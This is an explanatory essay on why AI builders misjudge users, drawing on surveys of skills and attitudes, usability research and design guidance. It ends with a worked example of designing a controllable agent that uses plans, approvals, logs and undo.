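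Suppose Marta needs 12 minutes to write a letter. Reading a chatbot's draft takes her 2 minutes, and one draft in five is so bad that she has to write the letter herself. With the chatbot, a letter takes her 4.4 minutes on average, so she saves more than half her time despite the bad drafts.

Now suppose she has an AI agent that orders building supplies. Placing an order herself takes 5 minutes. The agent gets only one order in 50 wrong, but returning the wrong goods and finding the right ones takes her 5 hours. That averages 6 minutes per order, so she would lose time by using the agent. If it showed her each order before sending it, and she could catch any mistake with a one-minute check, she would save nearly 4 minutes an order, even if the agent were no more accurate or predictable.

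## How builders' expectations differ from users'

Builders, the people who research, design, program or sell software, can differ from ordinary users in their computer skills, their values and their beliefs about what AI will do to the world. For example, the builders of an ordering agent like Marta's might well leave out the step that lets her check each order. They know how the agent chooses products and have watched it succeed hundreds of times, so the step may seem pointless to them.

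How a company can discover the problem depends on which of these differences is causing it. Builders who overestimate people's skills can find out by watching a few beginners use the product. Watching beginners won't reveal much to a company that has automated the part of a job people enjoy, or to one whose customers dislike AI because they expect it to leave their children without work.

### Adults' computer skills

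Between 2011 and 2015, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested how well people aged 16 to 65 could solve problems on a computer. The survey covered about 216,000 people in 33 countries. Nielsen (2016) summarised the results for designers in *The Distribution of Users' Computer Skills*. The computer test had 14 tasks in simulated programs, so that everyone faced the same difficulty. An easy task was to reply to three people at once by email, and a hard one was to book a meeting room using details scattered across several messages.

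| Level | Share of adults | A task of about this difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 14% | Delete an email |
| 1 | 29% | Find all the emails from John Smith |
| 2 | 26% | Find a document about sustainability that John Smith sent in October last year |
| 3 | 5% | Work out what percentage of John Smith's emails last month were about sustainability |
| Didn't take the computer test | 26% | |

The figures for levels 1 and 2 come from subtracting the other groups from the OECD's totals. Nielsen overstated the problem when he wrote that everyone in the last row was unable to use a computer. According to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*, 16 percent of adults lacked the ability and 10 percent were unwilling. The World Economic Forum's *The four levels of computer skills* (2017) divides that 16 percent into two groups. About 10 percent of adults had never used a computer, and about 5 percent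 failed a basic test of skills such as using a mouse or scrolling through a web page.

Even so, fewer than a third of adults reached level 2 or 3. More than 40 percent of people aged 25 to 34 reached those levels, compared with about 10 percent of people aged 55 to 65. Nielsen's advice to designers was "you are not the user". He assumed that practically everyone on a design team is at level 3, including the members who consider themselves less technical. He didn't report testing any designers, but most programmers could probably complete the meeting room task.

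For the latest round, in 2023, the OECD replaced this test with one of adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when there is no ready-made method and the situation may change. People took it on tablets, but it measures general problem solving more than computer skill. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* describes an example in which people use an interactive map to plan a drive. They have to get a child to school on time, buy groceries and be home by a set hour, then change the plan when something gets in the way.

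In the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 29 percent of adults scored at Level 1 or below, where problems have a single clear goal and only a few steps. That share ranged from 11 percent in Japan to 56 percent in Chile. Another 38.5 percent reached Level 2, where people can cope with changes that are easy to see and come one at a time. Only 5 percent reached the top level, the same share as in the earlier test, but the tests are too different to show whether people have become better with computers.

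Chatbots make some of the skills in the earlier test less necessary. Someone who can't sort and filter an inbox could ask an assistant with access to it how many of John Smith's emails were about sustainability. But they would still have to judge whether the answer was right, and the OECD's description of level 3 includes coping with unexpected results and evaluating the reliability of information. AI tools may therefore lower the skill needed to get an answer more than the skill needed to check it.

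### Why experts misjudge beginners

Builders could know these figures and still misjudge what people will find easy. One reason is that people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists and economists call the curse of knowledge. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton at Stanford, people tapped out the rhythms of famous songs while listeners tried to name them. The tappers had the tunes in their heads and expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but the listeners, who heard only the taps, recognised 3 out of 120.

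More expertise can make people worse at predicting how beginners will do. In 1999 the researcher Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would need for a complex task. Experts underestimated the time, and their predictions were less accurate than those of people with moderate experience. Hinds also tried several ways of correcting the experts' estimates, with little success. If that holds for software, watching someone use a program may help programmers more than being reminded that they aren't the users.

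Donald Norman explained how a designer and a user can end up with different ideas of the same product. The designer's model is the designer's understanding of how the product works, and the user's model is the user's. The designer and user usually don't meet, so the user has to build her model from what Norman called the system image, which is everything she can see of the product, including its controls, behaviour and any instructions.

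One of Norman's examples is a refrigerator with one cooling system and two controls. One control adjusts the cooling system, and the other sets how much of the cold air goes to each compartment. But one is labelled for the freezer and the other for the fresh food, which suggests that each compartment has its own cooling system. When an owner who thinks the freezer is too cold turns down the freezer control and the lettuce warms up, she has reasoned correctly from a misleading system image.

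A chatbot's system image is little more than an empty text box and fluent replies, so users can learn almost nothing from it about where the answers come from. The builders know more, but their understanding is incomplete too, because the chatbot's behaviour comes from training and they have to discover much of it by testing. They don't have an accurate mental model of mistakes as irregular as those Kelly and colleagues found, so they couldn't give users one by labelling the text box.

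### Cooper's case against programmers

Alan Cooper, a software designer and former programmer, thought the problem went deeper than forgetting what beginners don't know. In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (Cooper, 2004; first published in 1999), he jokingly calls programmers *Homo logicus*, a species slightly different from other humans. He argues that they give up simplicity for control and success for understanding, and that they "act like jocks". He also argues that they think about what is possible and ignore what is probable. A programmer with this habit might show every user a daily warning about a problem that could happen once in ten years.

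Cooper also claimed that programmers hold the real power over what gets built. Renczes explains in *The Inmates Are Running The Asylum*, a review of the book, that managers rely on programmers' time estimates when they bargain over which features to include. A programmer who dislikes a feature can therefore push it to the bottom of the list by overestimating how long it will take. Programmers then make hundreds of smaller decisions as they write the code, and according to Cooper they make them to suit themselves.

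Programmers disagree about whether Alan Cooper describes them fairly. *The Rise and Fall of Homo Logicus*, a developer's post on the blog Coding Horror, says that developers' greatest sin is considering themselves typical users. Another programmer, in *'The Inmates Are Running the Asylum' by Alan Cooper* (2015), praised the book's insights about design but called some of its advice on what programmers are like "truly awful".

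Cooper based his four differences on his own observations, so they are best read as claims to test. The OECD's results make a large difference in skill very likely, but they don't show that programmers want control and other people want simplicity. Some evidence suggests otherwise. More than half of the students in Findlater and McGrenere's menu study liked the customisable menu best.

### Tasks that workers want to hand over

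People can understand an AI tool well and still not want it to do a particular task. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations which parts of their jobs they would hand over to AI. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and two online work platforms between January and May 2025, and took the tasks from a US government database of occupations.

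Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview. They then rated tasks they knew from their own work, on a scale from 1 to 5, by how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task for them. Before rating each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job. Separately, 52 researchers and practitioners who had experience building AI agents rated how far AI could already do each task. Each task received ratings from at least two experts, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

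Workers' average rating was above the midpoint for 46 percent of the 844 tasks. Only 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 percent averaged 2 or less. When workers gave a rating of at least 3, their most common reason was that automating the task would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17 percent of tasks averaged above the midpoint. Several people in that sector wanted help with tedious parts of their projects but not with creating the content.

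Workers' ratings of which tasks they wanted AI to do correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of which tasks it could do (0.17). Workers were somewhat less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (−0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups.

| | Experts think AI can do it | Experts think AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
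| Workers want to hand it over | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| Workers don't want to hand it over | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Shao and colleagues then looked at whether start-ups were building what workers wanted. They had a language model match tasks to the descriptions of companies backed by Y Combinator, a prominent start-up investor. Forty-one percent of the matches were in the bottom row of the table. The mismatch they reported isn't strong, because the average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between the four groups. Start-ups seem to have neither sought out nor avoided the tasks that workers wanted to keep.

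The concentration on certain occupations is clearer. The five with the most matches were all in computing or business analysis. Founders may be building for the kind of work they know, as Cooper would predict. But programmers are also attractive customers for other reasons, such as being able to check much of an AI tool's work by running it.

The ten occupations where workers most wanted automation, by average rating, accounted for only 1.26 percent of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations, and a chatbot couldn't do many of the tasks an agent could. Still, it is a good reason not to treat usage logs as a measure of what workers want.

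#### Human involvement

Workers also saw more need for human involvement than the experts did. Both groups rated this on a five-level scale, from AI doing the task alone to a person being involved continuously. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same level for 27 percent, and a lower level for about a quarter. In 16 of the 104 occupations, including travel agents and proofreaders, the experts most often judged that AI could work alone.

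The survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", but Shao and colleagues treat the answers as the level of involvement workers want, which would make the gap a difference in values. A worker who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes would choose a high level even if she'd be glad never to do the task again. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about how good AI was in early 2025, and both sides might answer differently now.

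The study also has no data on which parts of their own jobs the experts would hand over. It compares what workers want with what experts think is possible, so it can't show that builders have different values. It does suggest that a builder who automates every task AI can do will often automate tasks people would rather keep. Its results also don't fit well with Cooper's contrast, because the ordinary workers saw more need for human control than the experts did.

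### What experts and the public expect from AI

The evidence for a difference in beliefs is much stronger. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared Pew Research Center's survey of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 with a survey of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They drew the experts from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences. The forecasts in the table are for the next 20 years, except the one about personal benefit.

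| Opinion | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
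| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The largest gap is on personal benefit. A third of the public weren't sure whether they would benefit, but even among those who gave a definite answer, about 84 percent of experts expected to, compared with 36 percent of the public. Both groups could be right, because the gap may come from their circumstances rather than their knowledge. Someone who makes a living from AI has good reason to expect to gain from it, and a bookkeeper may have good reason to expect to lose.

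Experts and the public hardly differ on other questions. They are about equally worried about inaccurate information, and 55 percent of each group are highly concerned about biased decisions. Majorities of both worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much. Pew Research Center also found that only 11 percent of experts and 9 percent of the public expected AI to be good for elections. Experts who are hopeful about AI therefore seem aware of its faults, but they expect the benefits to outweigh them, or to reach people like themselves.

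Nearly equal shares of experts and the public want more control over AI in their lives, which is another difficulty for Cooper's view. That kind of control is broader than control over a program's settings, though, so a programmer could still want far more settings than her customers do.

The survey probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, still nearly three times the public's.

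These experts are also only a rough stand-in for builders, because the conferences covered policy, social science and ethics as well as technology, and many of the presenters work at universities. Sixty percent of the university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, about the same share as among the public in Pew's 2026 survey. Among experts at private companies, who are the most likely to be building AI products, the share was 39 percent.

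Experts weren't more optimistic than the public about every job. Sixty-two percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. Neither survey can establish who will be right over 20 years. But a company run by people who expect AI to help nearly everyone may treat customers' reluctance as unfamiliarity that will pass, when some of it comes from a different forecast about jobs.

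### Pressure inside firms

Builders also face pressure from managers, rivals and investors, whatever they believe themselves. In 2011 Google's chief executive, Larry Page, tied part of employees' bonuses to the company's success in social networking, and Google launched its own network, Google+, the same year. In 2013 it began requiring a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. Many users protested, and Google dropped the requirement in 2015. The bonuses may not be why Google imposed the requirement, but they gave employees a reason to welcome new accounts whether or not people wanted them. A company can similarly raise its number of AI users by adding an AI feature to a program people already have, as Microsoft did with its assistant Copilot.

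Competition can also make companies hurry their products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. An advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about a space telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Investors wanted Google to have a rival to ChatGPT, but they also seem to have sold shares because of the error, so pressure from investors doesn't always favour speed over quality.

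Some firms now expect their staff to use AI as well as build it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling employees that using AI was a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Such requirements could widen the gap between builders and their customers, most of whom use AI less, though some builders could also learn what it's like to have a tool imposed on them.

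These cases count against Cooper's claim that programmers control software design, since at Google and Shopify the incentives came from senior management. But a few cases from large technology companies can't show how often such pressure leads a firm to build something its users dislike.

### Judging a product before using it

Builders can reasonably reply to complaints about their products that people are poor judges of things they haven't tried. Cooper partly agreed. According to Renczes, he warned that a company that adds whatever its customers request ends up with an incoherent product, because each customer gets a few features she wants and has to avoid the rest.

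Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust tested people's judgment of untried products in three studies published in 2005. The participants were undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190, who judged digital audio and video players, as CBS News reported. AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue* summarises the results. In the first study, students expected a player with more features to do more but to be harder to use, and they still preferred it. For example, they leaned towards a video player with 21 features over one with 7, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*

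In the second study, students chose the features for their players themselves. Most of them chose many, even though they again expected the extra features to make the players harder to use. In the third, students evaluated players with few, some or many features before and after using them. Ease of use mattered more to them afterwards, and what the player could do mattered less.

The change was large enough to reverse the majority's choice. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006) reports that 66 percent preferred the model with the most features when they judged by features alone, but 56 percent preferred a simpler one after using a player. It attributes these figures to different studies, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Up to 44 percent still preferred the model with the most features after use, so the title overstates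 the finding.

The students foresaw that a player with more features would be harder to use, but until they used one, they underestimated how much this would matter to them. Harvard Business Review's *Defeating Feature Fatigue* (2006) overstates this when it says that people who evaluate products they haven't used look only at the features.

People make a similar mistake when their own money is at stake. *Prior Valuation Bias* (2022) describes an experiment in which people could pay for a version of a game with extra controls. On average, they were willing to pay more than the controls could reasonably earn them in higher scores. Buyers soon stopped using the controls and ended up with lower payoffs than people who hadn't upgraded. They also gave up after too little practice, so opinions formed after a short trial can be mistaken too.

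#### What this means for AI tools

These experiments support the builders' reply, since people did misjudge products they hadn't used. But the findings don't help builders much, because people's mistake was to want too many features. If the same is true of AI features, customers who ask for them, or buy a product because of them, may be disappointed later. Strong early sales therefore don't prove that users will be satisfied. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust also built a mathematical model of this problem, in which a firm that chooses its number of features to maximize first purchases includes too many and may earn less from its customers over time.

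The experiments count equally against critics who say that users only want simple software. Most of the students chose the complicated player, even though they knew it would be harder to use. A company that sold only a simple player might lose customers before they could discover that they preferred it. So buyers' choices, as well as programmers' tastes, account for some of the clutter in software.

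"Feature fatigue hits experts as well as novices," Rust said in Entrepreneur's *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want*, adding that the researchers hadn't expected this. Even the most technically minded students preferred the simplest products after using them. Builders may therefore like simplicity as much as anyone when they use a product someone else made.

Unlike a video player, a chatbot can gain abilities without extra buttons. More capability needn't make it harder to operate, though it may make it harder to predict. The students also had no reason to object to video players in general, so the experiments can't show whether someone who refuses to use a chatbot because she distrusts its maker would change her mind after a week with it.

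Builders can also point out that a product doesn't need to please everyone. Renczes retells one of Cooper's examples, in which Chrysler showed focus groups a design for a new Dodge Ram pickup. Eighty percent hated it and the other 20 percent loved it. Chrysler built the truck anyway and made a lot of money. A company could do equally well with an AI tool that most people dislike, as long as they don't have to use it. But when a company switches on an AI feature for everyone who uses its software, the people who dislike it get it too.

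## How designers try to fit automation to users

Designers who aren't typical users can still make software that suits typical users, as long as they learn what those users need while the design is easy to change. John Gould and Clayton Lewis, two IBM researchers, described how to do this in the 1980s, and their approach became known as user-centred design.

### User-centred design

*Designing for usability* (Gould and Lewis, 1985) sets out three principles, which are that designers should focus on users from the start and throughout, measure how people use the system, and repeatedly revise and retest it. Gould and Lewis contrasted this approach with trying to get a design right the first time and with relying on written guidelines.

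Designers first meet the people who will use the product and watch them work. They then give people tasks to do on a prototype and record measures such as learning time, errors and requests for help. Ideally, they compare the results with targets they set beforehand. When the results fall short, the designers find out why, change the prototype and test it again.

Watching users can reveal problems that nobody has thought to report. *How to Design Usable Systems* (Gould, 1995) describes an IBM employee who watched customers install very large computers, which took about two weeks. IBM then colour-coded the cables and packed each manual with the equipment it described, among other changes, and installation time fell to a fifth of what it had been. Gould also knew of a team that was designing a system for a specific list of executives but had never visited their offices, which were in the same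 building.

Gould and Lewis asked about 450 designers at talks on human factors to list the main steps in developing a computer system. Fewer than one in five named all three of Gould and Lewis's principles, though the principles sound obvious, and about a quarter named none. Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, points out that these people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more interested in users than most of their colleagues. However, someone who leaves a step off a short list may still do it at work.

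More recent evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and change, suggests that many programmers still skip these steps. In *How Do Open Source Software Contributors Perceive and Address Usability?* (2020), 30 contributors described leaving users out of design. Forty-three said they evaluated usability with users, but this often meant waiting for complaints, and only four contributors had adopted traditional usability methods. One explained, "If it works for the developers, it works for the user." Companies with paying customers may do better.

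Cockton doubts that the three principles deserve all the credit Gould and Lewis gave them. The principles emerged during work on an IBM voicemail system, so that system's success can't show what happens when a team follows them from the start. He also thinks the designers could have foreseen some of what they learned from testing. For example, a user suggested a box for messages that still needed action, though basic knowledge of human memory might have led the team to add one. But the team hadn't thought of it, which is a good argument for testing.

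AI tools need more of this testing than older software did, because their answers vary and providers replace the models behind them.

### Direct manipulation or agents

When user tests show that people struggle with a task, designers can improve the interface or build a program that does the task for them. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology debated these alternatives at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

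Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects and sees the effect at once. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. He demonstrated a program that showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and the display changed within a tenth of a second.

Shneiderman began with people's ability to spot patterns by eye. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, people noticed odd lines of dots that they hadn't been looking for. The lines were drug arrests from a single day in one county. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. He also thought that users want to predict what software will do and to feel that they did the job themselves. Most importantly, he argued that people take responsibility for results when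 they feel in control of producing them.

Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else. She thought people would need them because the web was too large and changeable for anyone to arrange on a screen, new computer users had little training, and people had more to keep track of than they had time for. She also argued that a better interface wouldn't always help, because people don't want to do some tasks themselves. She said she wouldn't repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface.

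One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a music CD, accept no less than $9 and find a buyer within two months, and it would do the haggling.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted a great deal of automation as long as what users see stays predictable. For example, a computer may store pieces of a file all over a disk, but users still find the file where they saved it. Maes thought they still disagreed partly because Shneiderman studied mostly professionals with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people on the web.

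Experience with today's AI agents supports Maes on several points. Shneiderman thought conversing with computers in ordinary language had failed, but chatbots have since made it common. Workers surveyed by Shao and colleagues would gladly hand over many of their tasks, much as Maes would hand over her car. A press release from the computing society ACM (1997) gave the opposing view, that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. This view is also partly right, since workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed.

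But Maes limited her claim to applications in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right. An agent that orders building supplies or answers customers can do more harm, so Shneiderman's concerns about control apply to it more strongly. The CD-selling agent shows one way to address those concerns, since it could strike a poor bargain but could never sell for less than $9.

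### Levels of automation

Designers can automate a task partially. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model of automation with ten levels, based on a scale that Sheridan had helped develop in the 1970s.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
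| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A product can be at several levels of automation at once, because the model divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Suppose an agent helps Marta, the invented bookkeeper, to order supplies. It could count the stock and predict shortages without involving her, suggest three suppliers, and send an order only when she approves it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to consider first how each level of automation would affect people's workload, attention and skills, then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would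 be. They were wary of highly automated decisions where a mistake could be dangerous.

On this scale, the person loses some control with almost every step up. But Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and user control are two separate dimensions, and that good design can provide high levels of both.

Phone cameras fit Shneiderman's claim well. During the 1997 debate, a colleague took pictures with his autofocus camera, and almost all of them came out blurred. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a small central area, which was a poster behind the speakers. A modern phone automates much more, including finding faces and setting the exposure. But it also shows the picture beforehand, lets the user tap on something else to refocus, and makes a bad shot easy to delete.

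A car's airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so the driver can't approve it first, and nobody can undo it afterwards. Shneiderman accepted that some devices like this need full automation.

AI agents fall between the camera and the airbag. Marta could approve every order while she is at her desk, but she can't expect an agent to consult her if she wants it to buy sand whenever the price drops overnight. She can only set limits in advance and, if the supplier allows it, cancel an order in the morning.

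### Eighteen guidelines for AI products

The ten levels help designers decide how much to automate, but are little help with what to put on the screen. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for product teams, says designers had complained that they had no real rules and few tools for AI. Microsoft researchers responded by collecting existing advice.

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues started with 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 ideas, then dropped those that were too narrow, not specific to AI, or too vague, such as "build trust", which left 20. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of each in 13 products, and merged, split and removed guidelines until they had 18.

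Next, the researchers recruited 49 people with experience in designing or studying user interfaces. Each examined an AI feature in one of 20 popular products, such as an email program's filter or a navigation app's route planner, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. After the researchers removed duplicates and misunderstandings, there were 313 cases of a guideline being followed and 277 of one being broken. Participants judged another 89 cases neutral and thought the guideline didn't apply in 106. The researchers rewrote nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and a separate group of 11 experts preferred the new wording for eight of them.

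Four of the guidelines bear directly on common complaints about AI tools.

| Guideline | What designers should do | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Make clear what the system can do" | Help users understand its abilities | An activity tracker lists everything it measures |
| 8. "Support efficient dismissal" | Make unwanted help easy to dismiss or ignore | An online shop puts recommendations where customers can easily scroll past them |
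| 9. "Support efficient correction" | Make it easy to edit or recover from a mistake | A voice assistant displays the reminder it has created, with an option to edit it |
| 14. "Update and adapt cautiously" | Limit disruptive changes | A music app updates the list below the chosen song and leaves the one above alone |

The learning thermostat broke guideline 9, which is to make the system's mistakes easy to correct, because owners couldn't tell it that a change was a one-off. OpenAI broke guideline 14, which is to limit disruptive changes, when it withdrew GPT-4o with almost no notice. One participant pointed out that guideline 14 can be hard to check because a single session with a product reveals little about how it changes over time.

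In 2019, Amershi and colleagues found that AI products explained what they could do much better than how well they could do it. Their guideline 1, on making clear what the system can do, was among the most widely followed, but products often broke guideline 2, on helping users understand how often the system makes mistakes. Designers therefore often left out information that someone using an invoice reader, for example, would need to decide how carefully to check its output.

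#### Users' ratings

Amershi and colleagues tested whether the guidelines were relevant and clear to design professionals, most of whom they recruited through one large software company. They didn't test whether ordinary users preferred products that followed the guidelines.

In another 2019 study, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues built an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. People accepted it more readily when the researchers prepared them for its mistakes, for example by telling them how accurate it was. People also preferred a version that raised more false alarms to an equally accurate one that missed more requests, perhaps because false alarms were easy to ignore.

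In 2023 Tianyi Li and colleagues, including two of the guidelines' creators, tested the guidelines more directly. Participants compared descriptions of a product that followed a guideline with descriptions of one that broke it, and the researchers also varied how well the AI performed. People generally gave higher ratings to the products that followed the guidelines, but the benefit varied by guideline. The participants hadn't used any of the products they rated. As with the students' video players, people might misjudge how much they'd value an easy way to correct an AI tool until they had used it.

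### Plans, approvals, logs and undo

Most of the products in the 2019 study suggested, sorted or predicted things, whereas AI agents take actions for the user. Designers of agents now use four main methods to keep users in control: showing a plan first, asking for approval before steps with serious consequences, logging what the agent does, and letting users undo it.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses the first three. The user types a request, such as booking a shuttle to work, and the agent asks a question if the request is unclear. It then lists its planned steps in plain language. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, and the agent doesn't start until she accepts the plan. While it works, she can watch its web browser, pause the agent or take over the mouse. Afterwards, she can open each step to see what the agent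 did, with screenshots.

The prototype asks for approval based on whether an action can be undone. Its developers sorted the possible actions into three groups. The agent doesn't ask before actions that can always be undone, such as scrolling down a page. It must ask before actions that can never be undone, such as uploading a file. Other actions, such as clicking a button, can only sometimes be undone, so a language model judges whether the user needs to approve them. This last group is the hardest to handle because "next" and "buy" are both buttons, and the model can misjudge them.

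Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Participants generally wanted to approve payments and other risky steps, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding something to a shopping cart. Four wanted to be able to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

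A log helps only if people act on what they see in it. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, which could have made the whole calculation wrong, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was good enough, a reasonable choice for recipes.

The participants gave the prototype an average usability score of about 75 out of 100, where 68 is typical for software, but only 5 of the 12 said they would like to use it often. Eight complained that it was slow, so these answers don't show that people found the controls a burden. All 12 were somewhat familiar with agents, and half had recently used one that operates a computer, so ordinary users might have found the prototype harder to use.

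Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much a little human help could improve the results. They used a second language model to stand in for the user and gave it a person's notes on how to solve each of 162 research questions. The agent answered 30 percent correctly on its own and 52 percent with this helper, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. In 18 percent of tasks, the agent failed to give a final answer and the helper supplied one, so some of the improvement may not have come from collaboration. Newer models have long surpassed the one in this test and would probably need less help with such questions, but they would still need the user to make choices that depend on personal taste, such as which pizza to order.

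The prototype has no general undo, and many actions on the web can't have one. Designers can sometimes create one by delaying the action. Gmail's "undo send", for example, holds an email for a few seconds so the user can cancel it. An agent could similarly hold its orders until five o'clock to give Marta time to object, which is level 6 on the scale of automation.

### Approvals that nobody reads

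Approval requests protect only users who read them, and people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who almost always give the same answer have little reason to keep paying attention, like operators who learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

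Marta's one-minute check of each supply order saves time only if she catches more than about a third of the agent's mistakes. If she clicks "approve" without reading, she loses time compared with placing the orders herself, and she may also feel safer than she is.

People do heed many warnings, however. In a 2013 study, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analyzed more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Chrome users ignored 70 percent of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users ignored 33 percent. Neither group ignored more than about a quarter of warnings about harmful or fraudulent websites. The two browsers had different users, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that a warning's design and the danger it describes both affect whether people heed it.

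The best remedy is probably for agents to ask for permission less often. An agent doesn't need permission for an action it can undo or carry out in a separate copy of the user's files. The remaining requests are then more likely to matter. Each should show the details the user needs to judge, such as the item, quantity, price and address for a purchase, instead of asking whether the agent may "continue". Four people who tried Magentic-UI also wanted to be able to say what to change, not just approve or refuse.

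Experienced users may supervise an AI agent by watching for trouble instead of approving every step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often. Many of them are programmers, who can recognise trouble in code. People who know less about an agent's task might not notice a mistake until they see the result.

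### An agent that clears an inbox

Suppose a company adds a button marked "Clear my inbox" to its email program. Marta, who has 400 emails, presses it. An AI agent deletes the emails it considers unimportant, unsubscribes her from mailing lists and answers the rest. Even if it handles 99 percent of the emails correctly, it makes four mistakes, and she doesn't know which emails they involve. It might have deleted a supplier's new bank details or promised a customer a refund.

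The company could start its redesign by watching people deal with their email. It would soon find that many use the inbox as a to-do list, as Steve Whittaker and Candace Sidner reported in 1996. Marta leaves unpaid invoices there so she won't forget them. For her, an empty inbox would be a failure, even if the agent had sorted every email accurately. The designers would therefore change the agent's goal from emptying the inbox to removing what she no longer needs to see.

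They then replace the button's label with "Sort my inbox" and a line explaining that the agent won't delete or send anything without asking. When Marta presses it, she sees a plan:

| Emails | Number | What the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters | 230 | Move to the archive |
| Receipts and delivery notices | 110 | Move to a folder |
| Questions from customers | 12 | Draft replies |
| Unpaid invoices and anything unclear | 48 | Leave in the inbox |

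She opens the first group and finds a weekly price list that she needs from a builders' merchant. When she moves it to the last group, the agent asks whether to do the same every week or just this time. Having that choice would have helped the thermostat's owners.

Next, the designers make as many of the agent's actions reversible as they can. The agent archives emails instead of deleting them, so Marta can find any that it misjudged. It can therefore move 340 emails once she approves the plan, but it needs her approval to send each reply, because she can't take back a promise once the customer has read it. Each of the 12 drafts appears below the customer's question, with any price or date in bold, and she can edit it, send it or throw it away. There is no button to approve all 12 at once. In total, she checks one plan and 12 replies, instead of being interrupted 400 times by an agent that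 asks about every email.

When the agent finishes, it leaves a log of what it moved and why, with an undo button for each email and each group. If the company later replaces the model, the agent shows a full plan again before applying any of her standing instructions, in case the new model interprets them differently.

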